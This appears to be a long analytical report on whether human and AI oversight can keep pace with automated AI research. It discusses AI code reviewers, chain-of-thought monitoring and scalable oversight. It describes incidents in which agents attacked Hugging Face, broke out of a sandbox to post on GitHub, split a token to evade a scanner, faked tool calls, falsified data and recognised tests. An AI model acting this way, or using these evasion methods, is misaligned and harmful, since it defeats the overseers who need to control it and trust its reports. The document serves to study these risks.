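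The gain also depends on whether people keep looking for bugs themselves. According to O'Reilly, a technology publisher, human reviewers who work with the tool skim most changes for obvious problems and poor design, and assume that the agents have checked whether the code works. If so, the tool has partly replaced human bug-hunting instead of adding to it.

Developers of public projects seem less impressed by AI reviewers. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) cites research showing that developers accept only a minority of the suggestions from CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer. It also cites studies which found that, on agent-written code, developers adopt suggestions from AI far less often than suggestions from humans. These findings don't contradict Anthropic's figure of less than 1%, because a developer can agree with a suggestion and still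 decide that the change isn't worth making.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most agent-written changes on public projects got no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing for the rest. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb identified 2.8 million pull requests from agents and found signs of an AI review on 8.8%. About 84% of those had a review from the same product that wrote the code.

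### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Companies often let agents check their own work too. In a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers, 47% of 377 engineers and engineering leaders said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit sponsored the survey and has a commercial interest in persuading companies that they need a separate reviewer.

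Whether self-review is a problem depends on how much the reviewer's mistakes overlap with those of the author or other reviewers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two reviewers each miss 100 out of 1,000 defects. If their misses are independent, about 10 defects will get past both. If each reviewer misses half of the defects that the other misses, 50 will.

In general,

joint miss rate = m × q

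where m is the first reviewer's miss rate and q is the chance that the second reviewer also misses a defect that the first has missed. Anthropic's study of past incidents suggests that q was about two thirds for its AI reviewer, at least for bugs serious enough to cause an incident. With m at 10%, that would give a joint miss rate of 6.7%.

More copies of the same AI reviewer may not help much. If 5% of defects are of a kind the model can't recognise, a hundred copies will still miss that 5%.

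Several studies have found that different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that mistakes overlapped more between models from the same developer and between models that were individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. If that continues, a second AI reviewer will add less protection just as people come to rely more on AI reviewers.

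Some of the overlap in models' errors may be harmless. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* points out that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so accurate models may converge on them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three developers' models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical for human forecasters. Some of that correlation may also be harmless, because an event that nobody could have foreseen pushes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

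Using a different type of AI judge doesn't necessarily prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster, at grading work against set criteria. The two kinds of judge made correlated errors, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident mistakes.

None of these four studies measured how often AI reviewers miss the same bugs in agents' code, so the 5% in the example is only an illustration. Tests probably complement an AI reviewer better than a second AI reviewer would, because a test runs the code and doesn't depend on anyone reading it correctly. That advantage is smaller if the same agent wrote both the code and the tests.

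Human checks on AI reviewers are often poorly suited to finding errors that more than one AI system misses. In the LeadDev survey, 74% of respondents said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This catches false alarms, but somebody has to examine the changes that the tool passed to find what it missed. Only 22% said that their organisations track defects that reach users, so most of them have little basis for judging how much their reviewers miss.

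### Judging whether research is sound

The most impressive result for automated safety research comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). They built agents on Claude Opus 4.8 to do alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. The agents had to train ten kinds of unwanted behaviour out of small models, including deception, reward hacking and agreeing with users' false beliefs.

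Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, describe it in a short paper, train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and receive a score. The score combined three to five benchmarks, and for each one it measured how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

improvement = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

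Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of these improvements, so a method scored zero overall if it brought no improvement on one benchmark. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 40%. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

Much of the checking was automatic. One AI monitor read the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another rejected any method whose code differed materially from its paper. The system froze each paper before the agent saw a result, so the agent couldn't change its explanation to fit it. A separate program then tested the trained model, including on a benchmark that the agents never saw. These checks addressed whether the experiment ran as described and whether the effect carries over, which are two of the questions about experiment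 validity.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten unwanted behaviours. In every case, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the agents could revise their methods after seeing results, while the researchers couldn't. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it benefited from luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They see it as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

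The experiment is better evidence that agents can do safety research than that they can judge it. People had already decided what counted as success by choosing the benchmarks. Those choices mattered because when the agents optimised a method for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to problems that benchmarks or automated audits can measure.

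Much of alignment research can't be scored reliably. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automating it could therefore fail even if the agents are honest and capable of finding a solution. Their work could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and a company could then train a dangerous successor that it believed was safe. The argument doesn't establish how often this would happen, but it is plausible because AI reviewers missed flaws when they read only the text of agents' papers.

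Even a correct verdict from an AI reviewer may not be enough, because somebody also needs the authority to stop a project that has gone wrong. Kirgis and colleagues' agents, for example, never started over despite repeated rejections from their own AI reviewers.

### Watching how agents behave

Chen and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.8 to search the records of 1,601 attempts for cheating, and it found 39 cases (2.4%). Most involved resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and none of the 39 became the method reported for any behaviour. However, the same model had also done the research, so the monitor and the researchers may have shared blind spots, and the true rate could be higher.

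The records included each agent's chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem before it acts or answers. This text can help a monitor tell an honest mistake from a deliberate one. If an agent does badly on an experiment meant to make its successor safer, its actions might look the same whether it couldn't do the task or chose not to, but its chain of thought might show which. But a chain of thought is an incomplete record of what goes on inside the model, and it may leave out the real reason for a decision.

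According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that the monitoring was less dependable in GPT-6 Astra than in the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company measured how well other models could monitor Astra. After Astra did a task, a second model answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. Some monitors saw only the chain of thought, some saw only the actions and final output, and some saw everything. OpenAI then compared the monitors' answers with the truth, counting both missed cases and false alarms.

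Monitors given only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol, mostly because Astra tends to write down less of its reasoning. Much of the difference disappeared when Astra wrote more. Monitors given everything, which is the kind OpenAI uses on Astra in practice, also generally did worse with Astra, even though monitors given only the actions did better.

OpenAI also tested Astra by telling it to avoid detection, and it sometimes succeeded. This doesn't show that it does so unprompted. OpenAI says Astra is more likely than Sol to follow safety restrictions, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. That is encouraging, but a model that is harder to monitor could also receive fewer flags for the same behaviour.

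Outside tests of Astra gave mixed results. The UK's AI Security Institute found no unprompted sabotage of safety research. But in the Institute's simulated cybersecurity challenges, Astra attacked open-source projects outside the scope of the task. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so the Institute couldn't tell whether it would attack real targets.

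In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote in its chain of thought that it might be in a test, so Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence of how well aligned Astra was. Without the chain of thought, Apollo would have had less reason to discount those rates.

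OpenAI warns that if later models show similar declines, it will probably soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It is investigating alternatives, such as monitoring a model's internal activity, but says it doesn't know whether they will be enough. Fortune (2026) reports that some safety experts were more worried about the precedent set by Astra's design, a "looped" version of the transformer, than about Astra itself. They feared that other companies would extend the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought readable.

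### When the overseer is weaker

A company can check a new model with an older one it already trusts, but the older model will usually be less capable. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the aim of scalable oversight research as enabling a weaker system to supervise a stronger one reliably. In one method, called debate, two strong models argue opposite sides and a weaker judge decides between them. The hope is that the judge can spot the better argument more easily than it could find the answer alone.

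Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied the problem with games between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it. They gave each model a rating in each role, using the Elo system from chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where G is the overseer's rating in that game and H is its opponent's. Equal ratings give a 50% chance, and a 400-point disadvantage gives about 9%.

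A model's rating in a game can rise faster or slower than its general ability, so Engels and colleagues also measured how the two are related. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the opponent's general ability were 400 points higher than the overseer's.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
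| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious code in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The result for debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time.

These estimates already account for oversight in stages, which Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model that checks the next. Smaller gaps in capability make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. In a hypothetical case where direct oversight would work 30% of the time, two stages that each work 60% of the time would raise the chance of success to 36%. If each stage worked only half the time, the chance would fall to 25%.

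The games are harder than most real oversight in one respect, because the opponent is always trying to win. Most bugs and weak experiments don't involve an agent trying to deceive anyone, so the 10% for Backdoor Code isn't an estimate of how many ordinary bugs a weaker reviewer would find. The games are easier than real oversight in other respects, because the malicious code was often obvious to people and real projects spread code across many files. The models also date from early 2025 and were role-playing, so the percentages are less informative than the general pattern, which is that oversight works best in tasks where extra ability helps the overseer more than its opponent.

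More recent experiments with less hostile models had better results. In April 2026 Anthropic gave agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The score ran from 0%, where the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, to 100%, where it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000. However, people chose the problem and the scoring, and, as mentioned earlier, the agents' method didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

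Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten unwanted behaviours, close to the 72% scored by the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. This suggests a weaker model can do useful work on its successor when the gap is small and the problems are known. The experiment didn't test whether a weaker model would notice a new kind of problem.

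### Paying for the overseers and checking them

Automated oversight can grow with research output, but its cost grows too. At $20 a review, the team that produced 800 changes a day after a year would spend $16,000 a day on automated review. That's the same rate as paying a person $80 an hour for reviews that take 15 minutes each, so at these prices the main advantage of automated review is that more of it is available. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's work that involves tools, inside the company and for customers, and says that doing so for customers has a "significant compute cost". Since monitoring and experiments use the same chips, a company short of compute has a reason to monitor less.

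People also have to check the AI overseers, but this checking doesn't need to grow as fast as the research. If experts examine 300 randomly chosen changes that an AI reviewer has passed and find no defects, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the passed changes are defective. The same sample size is enough whether the reviewer has passed 10,000 changes or a million, so a fixed number of experts could oversee a rapidly growing volume of routine code.

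This check works only for defects that the experts can recognise, and they would have to repeat it whenever the agents or the reviewer changed, because the old sample wouldn't apply to the new system. A 1% limit may be acceptable for bugs in an internal website, but it would allow up to 10,000 defects among a million changes. If even one of those could corrupt the training of a successor model, the team would need a much larger sample or a different kind of check.

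## The argument that the oversight gap is the central risk

A defect in a successor model's training does the most damage if that model goes on to do the research for the next one. This possibility is behind an argument that the oversight gap is the main danger in automating AI research. Chan and colleagues and Anthropic each make parts of the argument. Put together, it has five premises:

1. Research output will grow faster than the oversight that people achieve.
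2. Errors or unwanted aims that nobody detects can pass into successor models.
3. Competition rewards developers who cut checks.
4. Automated oversight won't fully close the gap.
5. Faster progress leaves less time to correct mistakes.

The oversight gap widens if research grows faster than people can check it and AI reviewers can't check the rest. How dangerous that is depends on what gets through and whether it reaches the next model. Competition and speed then affect whether anyone fixes the problem in time. Even if all five premises are true, they show only that the gap is dangerous. Showing that it is the central risk also requires comparing it with other dangers.

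### Three incidents at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

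*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents findings from six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents had turned an internal service for downloading software into a message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to fool the program that would score them, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. According to OpenAI, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

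The agents' behaviour, their containment and human oversight all contributed to the attack. The agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined it anyway. The containment was faulty because many research jobs shared one login for the download service, which had vulnerabilities nobody knew about. Staff had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the download service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the faults it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day, agents started the message board used in the attack.

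IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises the missed warnings and the gaps in monitoring and governance. That emphasis seems right, though the problem wasn't a shortage of reviewers. Staff noticed the signs, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand what the message board meant. OpenAI also had software for monitoring chains of thought, but had used it mainly on internal coding agents and not on research jobs. In Chan and colleagues' terms, OpenAI had oversight capacity that it didn't use. The agents' behaviour started the breach and faulty containment allowed it, but oversight offered the best chance of preventing it because the warnings began weeks earlier.

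OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models tended to stop when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. During a test on the NanoGPT speedrun, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack. The competition's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in, and posted its results to GitHub.

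OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on its failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. The model's behaviour was the main cause of this incident, and weak containment contributed. OpenAI had limited the model's use and was watching it, so it caught the behaviour that the tests before deployment had missed.

OpenAI published that account on 20 July, the same day it found evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack had ended a week earlier, and Hugging Face had already disclosed it. OpenAI itself caught the problem where it was monitoring closely and was slow to recognise it where it wasn't, though this isn't a controlled comparison.

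The third incident came in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent in a training run got past a network filter and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI stopped the run. The main cause seems to have been a containment failure, although OpenAI had been tightening its network restrictions since July. The agent's willingness to exploit the gap also mattered, but nothing in the report suggests that there were too few reviewers.

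According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during pre-release tests. But the three OpenAI incidents are better evidence that agents can get past their controls than that research is outgrowing people's ability to check it.

### Whether research will outgrow its checks

Some software companies moved enough people into review to keep up, but others didn't. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that every category of research activity at OpenAI has increased since the start of 2026. In the July investigation, Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 agent transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They say an investigation like theirs would have been completely infeasible in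 the time available without AI help.

One reason to doubt the premise is that large experiments are slow and need scarce chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has enough chips to run 20 large experiments a week and an expert needs two hours to check each one. Checking them takes 40 hours a week, whether agents propose 50 experiments or 5,000. If the company triples its chips in a year, checking takes 120 hours a week, which it could cover by training a few more experts. Reviewers would fall behind much faster if they had to check everything the agents wrote.

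Scarce chips also keep people involved in the biggest decisions. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* points out that dividing compute among research projects depends on bureaucracy and internal politics, which are much harder to automate than coding. Managers can ask for evidence each time, before they commit the chips.

This objection works for large experiments but much less well for small ones. Karpathy's agent ran 700 small experiments in two days, and companies use results from such experiments to decide which large ones to run. A manager could therefore review every large experiment and still choose badly because of a false result that nobody checked. Counting experiments also leaves out what agents do while they work. A reviewer who looked only at the July agents' final answers could easily have missed the message board.

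Some people doubt that agents will contribute enough for the oversight gap to matter. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of claims about AI's abilities, disputed in September that GPT-6 Astra is artificial general intelligence, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026). If Marcus is right, people may keep making the hardest research decisions for longer and retain more of their understanding of the work. Hyperdimensional considers the possibility that human researchers were already finding most of the practical efficiency gains, in which case automation might raise those gains from 400% a year to only 480%.

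Even if progress is slow, there may be a lot to check. Agents that find few improvements can still produce a great deal of code and many failed experiments, which would give the company much more to review and little benefit.

If AI output outgrows human oversight only in routine code and small experiments, a company can reserve its experts for reviewing decisions that commit a lot of compute. The gap would still grow, but mostly in work that does less damage when it goes wrong.

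### How errors could reach a successor

OpenAI's investigation of the July breach describes how a flaw in a training task can train a model to cheat. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward when it succeeds at a task, which makes whatever it did more likely in future. One task was to recreate a software library without seeing the original. An agent found a way into where OpenAI kept the original, copied it and received the reward. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating increased over the training runs that led to the models in the July breach.

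The main model in the attack had also been in training while agents were using an earlier message board and getting internet access through the download service. OpenAI thinks this training rewarded improvised communication between agents, which probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to them. It also says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that the model can solve every task in the intended way. More tasks mean more chances to reward the wrong behaviour, so a larger volume of research raises the risk of passing on errors.

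This explanation comes from OpenAI alone. Wijk and colleagues' remit didn't include how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine that question, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. The case also doesn't show errors passing from one model to the next, which is part of the full premise. When OpenAI stopped all work with the main model in July, it also stopped training and running models derived from it, but that doesn't establish that they had inherited its behaviour.

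Research results can also spread before anyone has time to withdraw them. The long-horizon model's unauthorised GitHub submission contained a better schedule for adjusting the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the method, and six later record entries cited it. When another company tested Claude Opus 4.7 on the speedrun, that model also used the method and credited OpenAI's submission. This method was useful, and the competition provided a way to test it, but a false result could spread just as quickly where no such test exists.

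Even if errors do pass on, they may not build up. Suppose each generation of models adds n undetected faults, and each existing fault leads to an average of k faults in the next generation:

faults in the next generation = k × faults in this one + n

If k is below 1, old faults disappear faster than they reproduce, and the total settles at n/(1 − k). With ten new faults per generation, that is 20 faults if half survive each time and 100 if 90% do. If k is above 1, the total keeps growing. At 1.2, it reaches about 260 after ten generations, and halving the number of new faults would delay that by only three or four generations.

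Nobody has measured k. It is probably below 1 for ordinary bugs, since engineers replace code and train new models on new data. It could exceed 1 for a fault that affects how a model does research, such as a tendency to reward its successor for taking the same shortcut it does. Anthropic considers this possible, warning that the rare misalignment in today's models could become more frequent and less understood as those models build their successors, until people lose control of them. OpenAI's evidence that bad habits grew during a training run makes this more plausible, but it doesn't show that they grow from one model to the next.

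Most faults would also be harmless or easy to notice. If a company adopts a useless training method, its next model will be slightly worse than expected, and someone may look into why. Faults that make a model look better or safer than it is are the most likely to go undetected, because they give nobody a reason to look.

The size of the oversight gap and the harm from faults that go unnoticed need separate estimates. Suppose one company leaves 10,000 changes to internal tools unchecked, and 1% of them have a fault that takes five hours to repair. The repairs take 500 hours in total. Another company leaves only ten safety tests unchecked, but one of them wrongly clears a model that sabotages research. The first company has a thousand times as many unchecked items, but the second is in far more danger.

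If errors reach successor systems but then fade, the main danger in each generation comes from the few severe errors. But if some kinds of error compound from one generation to the next, even a small oversight gap could eventually become dangerous.

### Competition and the cost of defects

As in the earlier example of a research project, automation raises the reward for dropping checks. Competition raises it further. Anthropic says companies will have to make difficult safety decisions under competitive and geopolitical pressure. If several of them agreed to pause, each would have a strong incentive to continue secretly, since it could take the lead while the others waited. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that investors are also backing self-improving AI. One start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars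 to pursue it.

Some people have criticised how companies handle this pressure. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had criticised a company post on safety, arguing that it subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. But this is one former employee's reading of a blog post, and it concerns the release of models, not checks on the research that produces them.

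Developers also have a commercial reason to catch defects. After the July breach, for example, OpenAI had to rebuild a computing cluster and stop all work with a family of research models.

That reason is weaker when other people bear the cost. Suppose a check costs $1 million and removes a 1% chance of a fault that would cost the developer $50 million and everyone else $500 million. The check saves the developer $0.5 million on average, which is less than its price. If the cost to everyone else is included, the average saving is $5.5 million and the check is worthwhile. Lawsuits and lost customers would make the developer pay for some of the wider damage, but only if people found out what had caused it.

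OpenAI's behaviour after the incidents counts against the strongest version of the premise, that competition makes restraint impossible. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, and the company paused some of its work. But it was responding to problems it had already found, so the pause is weak evidence of how much it would spend looking for unknown ones.

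The July breach isn't good evidence that competition caused anyone to cut back on checks, either. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests two days after finding a serious compromise, but its explanation is that important information didn't reach the right people, which could also happen at a company with no rivals.

If competition weakens only some checks, the ones that protect outsiders are the most vulnerable. A company might carefully test whether its next model will score well but spend too little on finding out whether its agents could harm people outside the company.

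### Whether AI overseers can make up the difference

OpenAI says its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. It also tested its auto-review system on a sample of the July runs. This system uses another model to check risky actions before an agent takes them, and in these preliminary experiments it would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These results suggest that better use of existing tools could have prevented the breach, which weakens the premise that automated oversight will leave a gap.

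But OpenAI already knew what had happened when it ran both checks, which makes the tools look better than they might on a new kind of problem. The agents also made detection easier by writing openly about their plans. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their data showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, in which the transcript shows one command but the agent ran another. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests. In the cases they saw, the agents wanted to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators, and seemed uninterested in altering their chains of thought. Agents that were trying to deceive a monitor would be harder for it to catch.

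Monitors can also miss a plan if they check each action separately. In another test, the long-horizon model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked it for using an authentication token, a kind of password, the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. In response, OpenAI built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. When OpenAI repeated a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity.

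AI systems were less reliable at explaining what had happened in July. Wijk and colleagues relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, and spent about $400,000 on model use at public prices. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it. The agents made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on Sol, so the investigators couldn't rule out that it was misleading them. They believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors.

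An alert also has to lead to action. In June, OpenAI's security tool worked and staff investigated the alert, but the run continued. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. A rule like this reduces the harm from hesitation, but it could also cause so many needless pauses that staff raise the threshold for an alert.

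If AI overseers can close the gap for visible misbehaviour but not for flawed reasoning, people can spend less time watching agents and more time judging research. Judging the research would still require enough experts, but the total volume of agents' work would matter less.

### How much time is left for corrections

The July agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers by the afternoon of 11 July, a day after one of them found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet. But OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to contain the problem after it first saw a message board in late May. Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the breach was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". That is her personal view, and the September incidents suggest that warnings haven't stopped yet.

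Faster progress doesn't have to leave less time for corrections if safety research speeds up too. Suppose a company produces a new model every 12 months and takes six months to find and fix a safety problem. Agents can speed up the four months of research, but not the two months of discussions and decisions.

| Speed of AI research | Time between models | Time to fix a problem if safety research speeds up equally | Time to fix it if safety research gains half the speed |
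|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 3 times faster | 4 months | 3.3 months | 4.7 months |
| 6 times faster | 2 months | 2.7 months | 3.3 months |

In the last column, safety research goes 1.5 times faster when AI research goes three times faster, and three times faster when AI research goes six times faster. At three times the current speed, the company can still fix a problem before the next model arrives, but only if safety research keeps pace. At six times the speed, it can't fix the problem in time even if safety research keeps pace, because the human decisions alone take two months.

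Agents have made good progress on safety problems that benchmarks can measure. But Chan and colleagues expect that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure. If models hide misbehaviour, for example, a safety score could improve while the underlying problem stays the same.

A company can also make more time for corrections by delaying its next model, as OpenAI has done with its pauses. Faster discoveries therefore leave less time for corrections only if the company keeps going at full speed. If progress speeds up moderately and companies are willing to wait, they may have enough time to fix the problems they know about. But with silent errors, nobody knows there is a reason to wait.

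### How the oversight gap compares with other risks

Many prominent people worry about AI systems building their successors. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among those who have warned that autonomous replication and improvement could threaten humanity's existence. It adds that the EU's AI Act and a White House memorandum on national security raise AI's ability to develop better AI as a key concern. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) writes that he isn't sure society is ready for the changes that research without human involvement would bring.

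In September 2026 Hinton, Bengio, Clark, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and other researchers published a paper on the subject. Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026) reports tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. If that happens, output will probably grow greatly and there may be less time for corrections. But a forecast of automation doesn't show that oversight will fail, and someone can fear self-improving AI without ranking the oversight gap above every other risk.

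Hyperdimensional takes a middle position. It expects the automation of AI research to justify targeted policy, but advises policymakers to "keep the hysterics to a minimum" because nobody knows whether automation will transform the field or simply speed it up.

"Central" could mean that the oversight gap is the largest risk, or that other protections depend on closing it. Nobody has estimates good enough to settle whether it is the largest. It's easier to examine how the gap relates to three other dangers: misuse, the concentration of power and institutions that can't adapt.

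Even if a company understands its research perfectly, somebody else can misuse the resulting model to cause harm. OpenAI expects attackers to copy the methods of the July agents and considers this a credible near-term threat to businesses. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks, and that defenders now struggle to fix them fast enough. Chan and colleagues point out that the order in which capabilities arrive also matters. If AI gets better at predicting attacks before it gets better at helping people make weapons, automated research could make the world safer.

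Oversight still affects misuse, because developers use the same research process to build safeguards and to test what their models can do. If those tests are wrong, a company may release a dangerous model believing it is safe. But better oversight of research wouldn't stop someone who had stolen a model or trained one for misuse.

Power could become more concentrated even as a company's own oversight improves. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who objected to Anthropic using its best model for frontier research while restricting others from doing the same. Howard argued that this increases a dangerous imbalance of power. He would rather open self-improving AI to as many people as possible than slow it down. That might spread power more widely, but it would also give more people the means to misuse AI, and there would be more research loops to oversee.

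Society may also have little oversight of research that only a few people run, even if those people understand it well. Anthropic describes a future in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or more, and warns that governments could use such efficiency for mass surveillance. Perfectly obedient agents would make this easier. A narrow oversight gap inside a company therefore does not protect society from the people who run the company.

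Institutions could also fail to adapt even if the research is sound and nobody intends harm. Chan and colleagues worry that workers could lose their jobs faster than they can retrain, and that governments under pressure could respond with hasty or unenforceable rules. Rapid progress might instead push governments into useful reforms, and AI forecasting tools could help them prepare. Change outside the companies may be slower than progress inside them. Anthropic notes that even with more intelligence, nobody can learn in a weekend what a drug does over decades, or hold an election before the date a constitution has fixed. Such delays would give institutions more time to adapt, but the people overseeing the research may not have that time.

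## Measuring and narrowing the gap

Nobody outside the leading AI companies knows how large their oversight gaps are, and the companies may not know either. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. Several, such as benchmark scores, staff numbers and how companies divide their compute, concern how much of the work AI does, and six relate more directly to oversight.

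### Six measures of oversight

Time-tracking software could record how many hours researchers spend reviewing agents' work, writing code or designing experiments. Researchers could spend more hours on review and still fall behind. If review time rises by half while output triples, each piece of work gets half as much attention on average. The software also wouldn't distinguish careful reading from a document left open on screen, and staff may object to it over privacy. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish figures on how its researchers divide their time, although both publish a good deal about how much their agents do.

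A company could also track defects by level of review. For a random sample of agents' pull requests, data analyses and training logs, it would record who reviewed each one, any defects, how serious they were and when somebody found them. Chan and colleagues think this comes closest to measuring the gap itself, but it takes the most work. The results are easy to misread because people review risky changes more carefully. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 risky changes contain 20 defects and careful review catches 15, while 900 routine changes contain 18 defects and nobody reviews them. After review, 5% of the risky changes are still defective, compared with 2% of the routine ones, so review appears to make code worse. A company could avoid this mistake by choosing some routine changes at random for careful review. Anthropic has published a retrospective estimate that automated review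 would have caught a third of the bugs behind past incidents, but it doesn't compare levels of review.

Tests with planted faults measure oversight more directly. In Chan and colleagues' version, a company tells an AI system to sabotage experiments or insert malicious code in a copy of its research environment, and counts how often its safeguards catch the attempt. A company could plant ordinary mistakes in the same way and use them to estimate how many real ones its reviewers miss:

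real errors ≈ real errors found × (planted errors / planted errors found)

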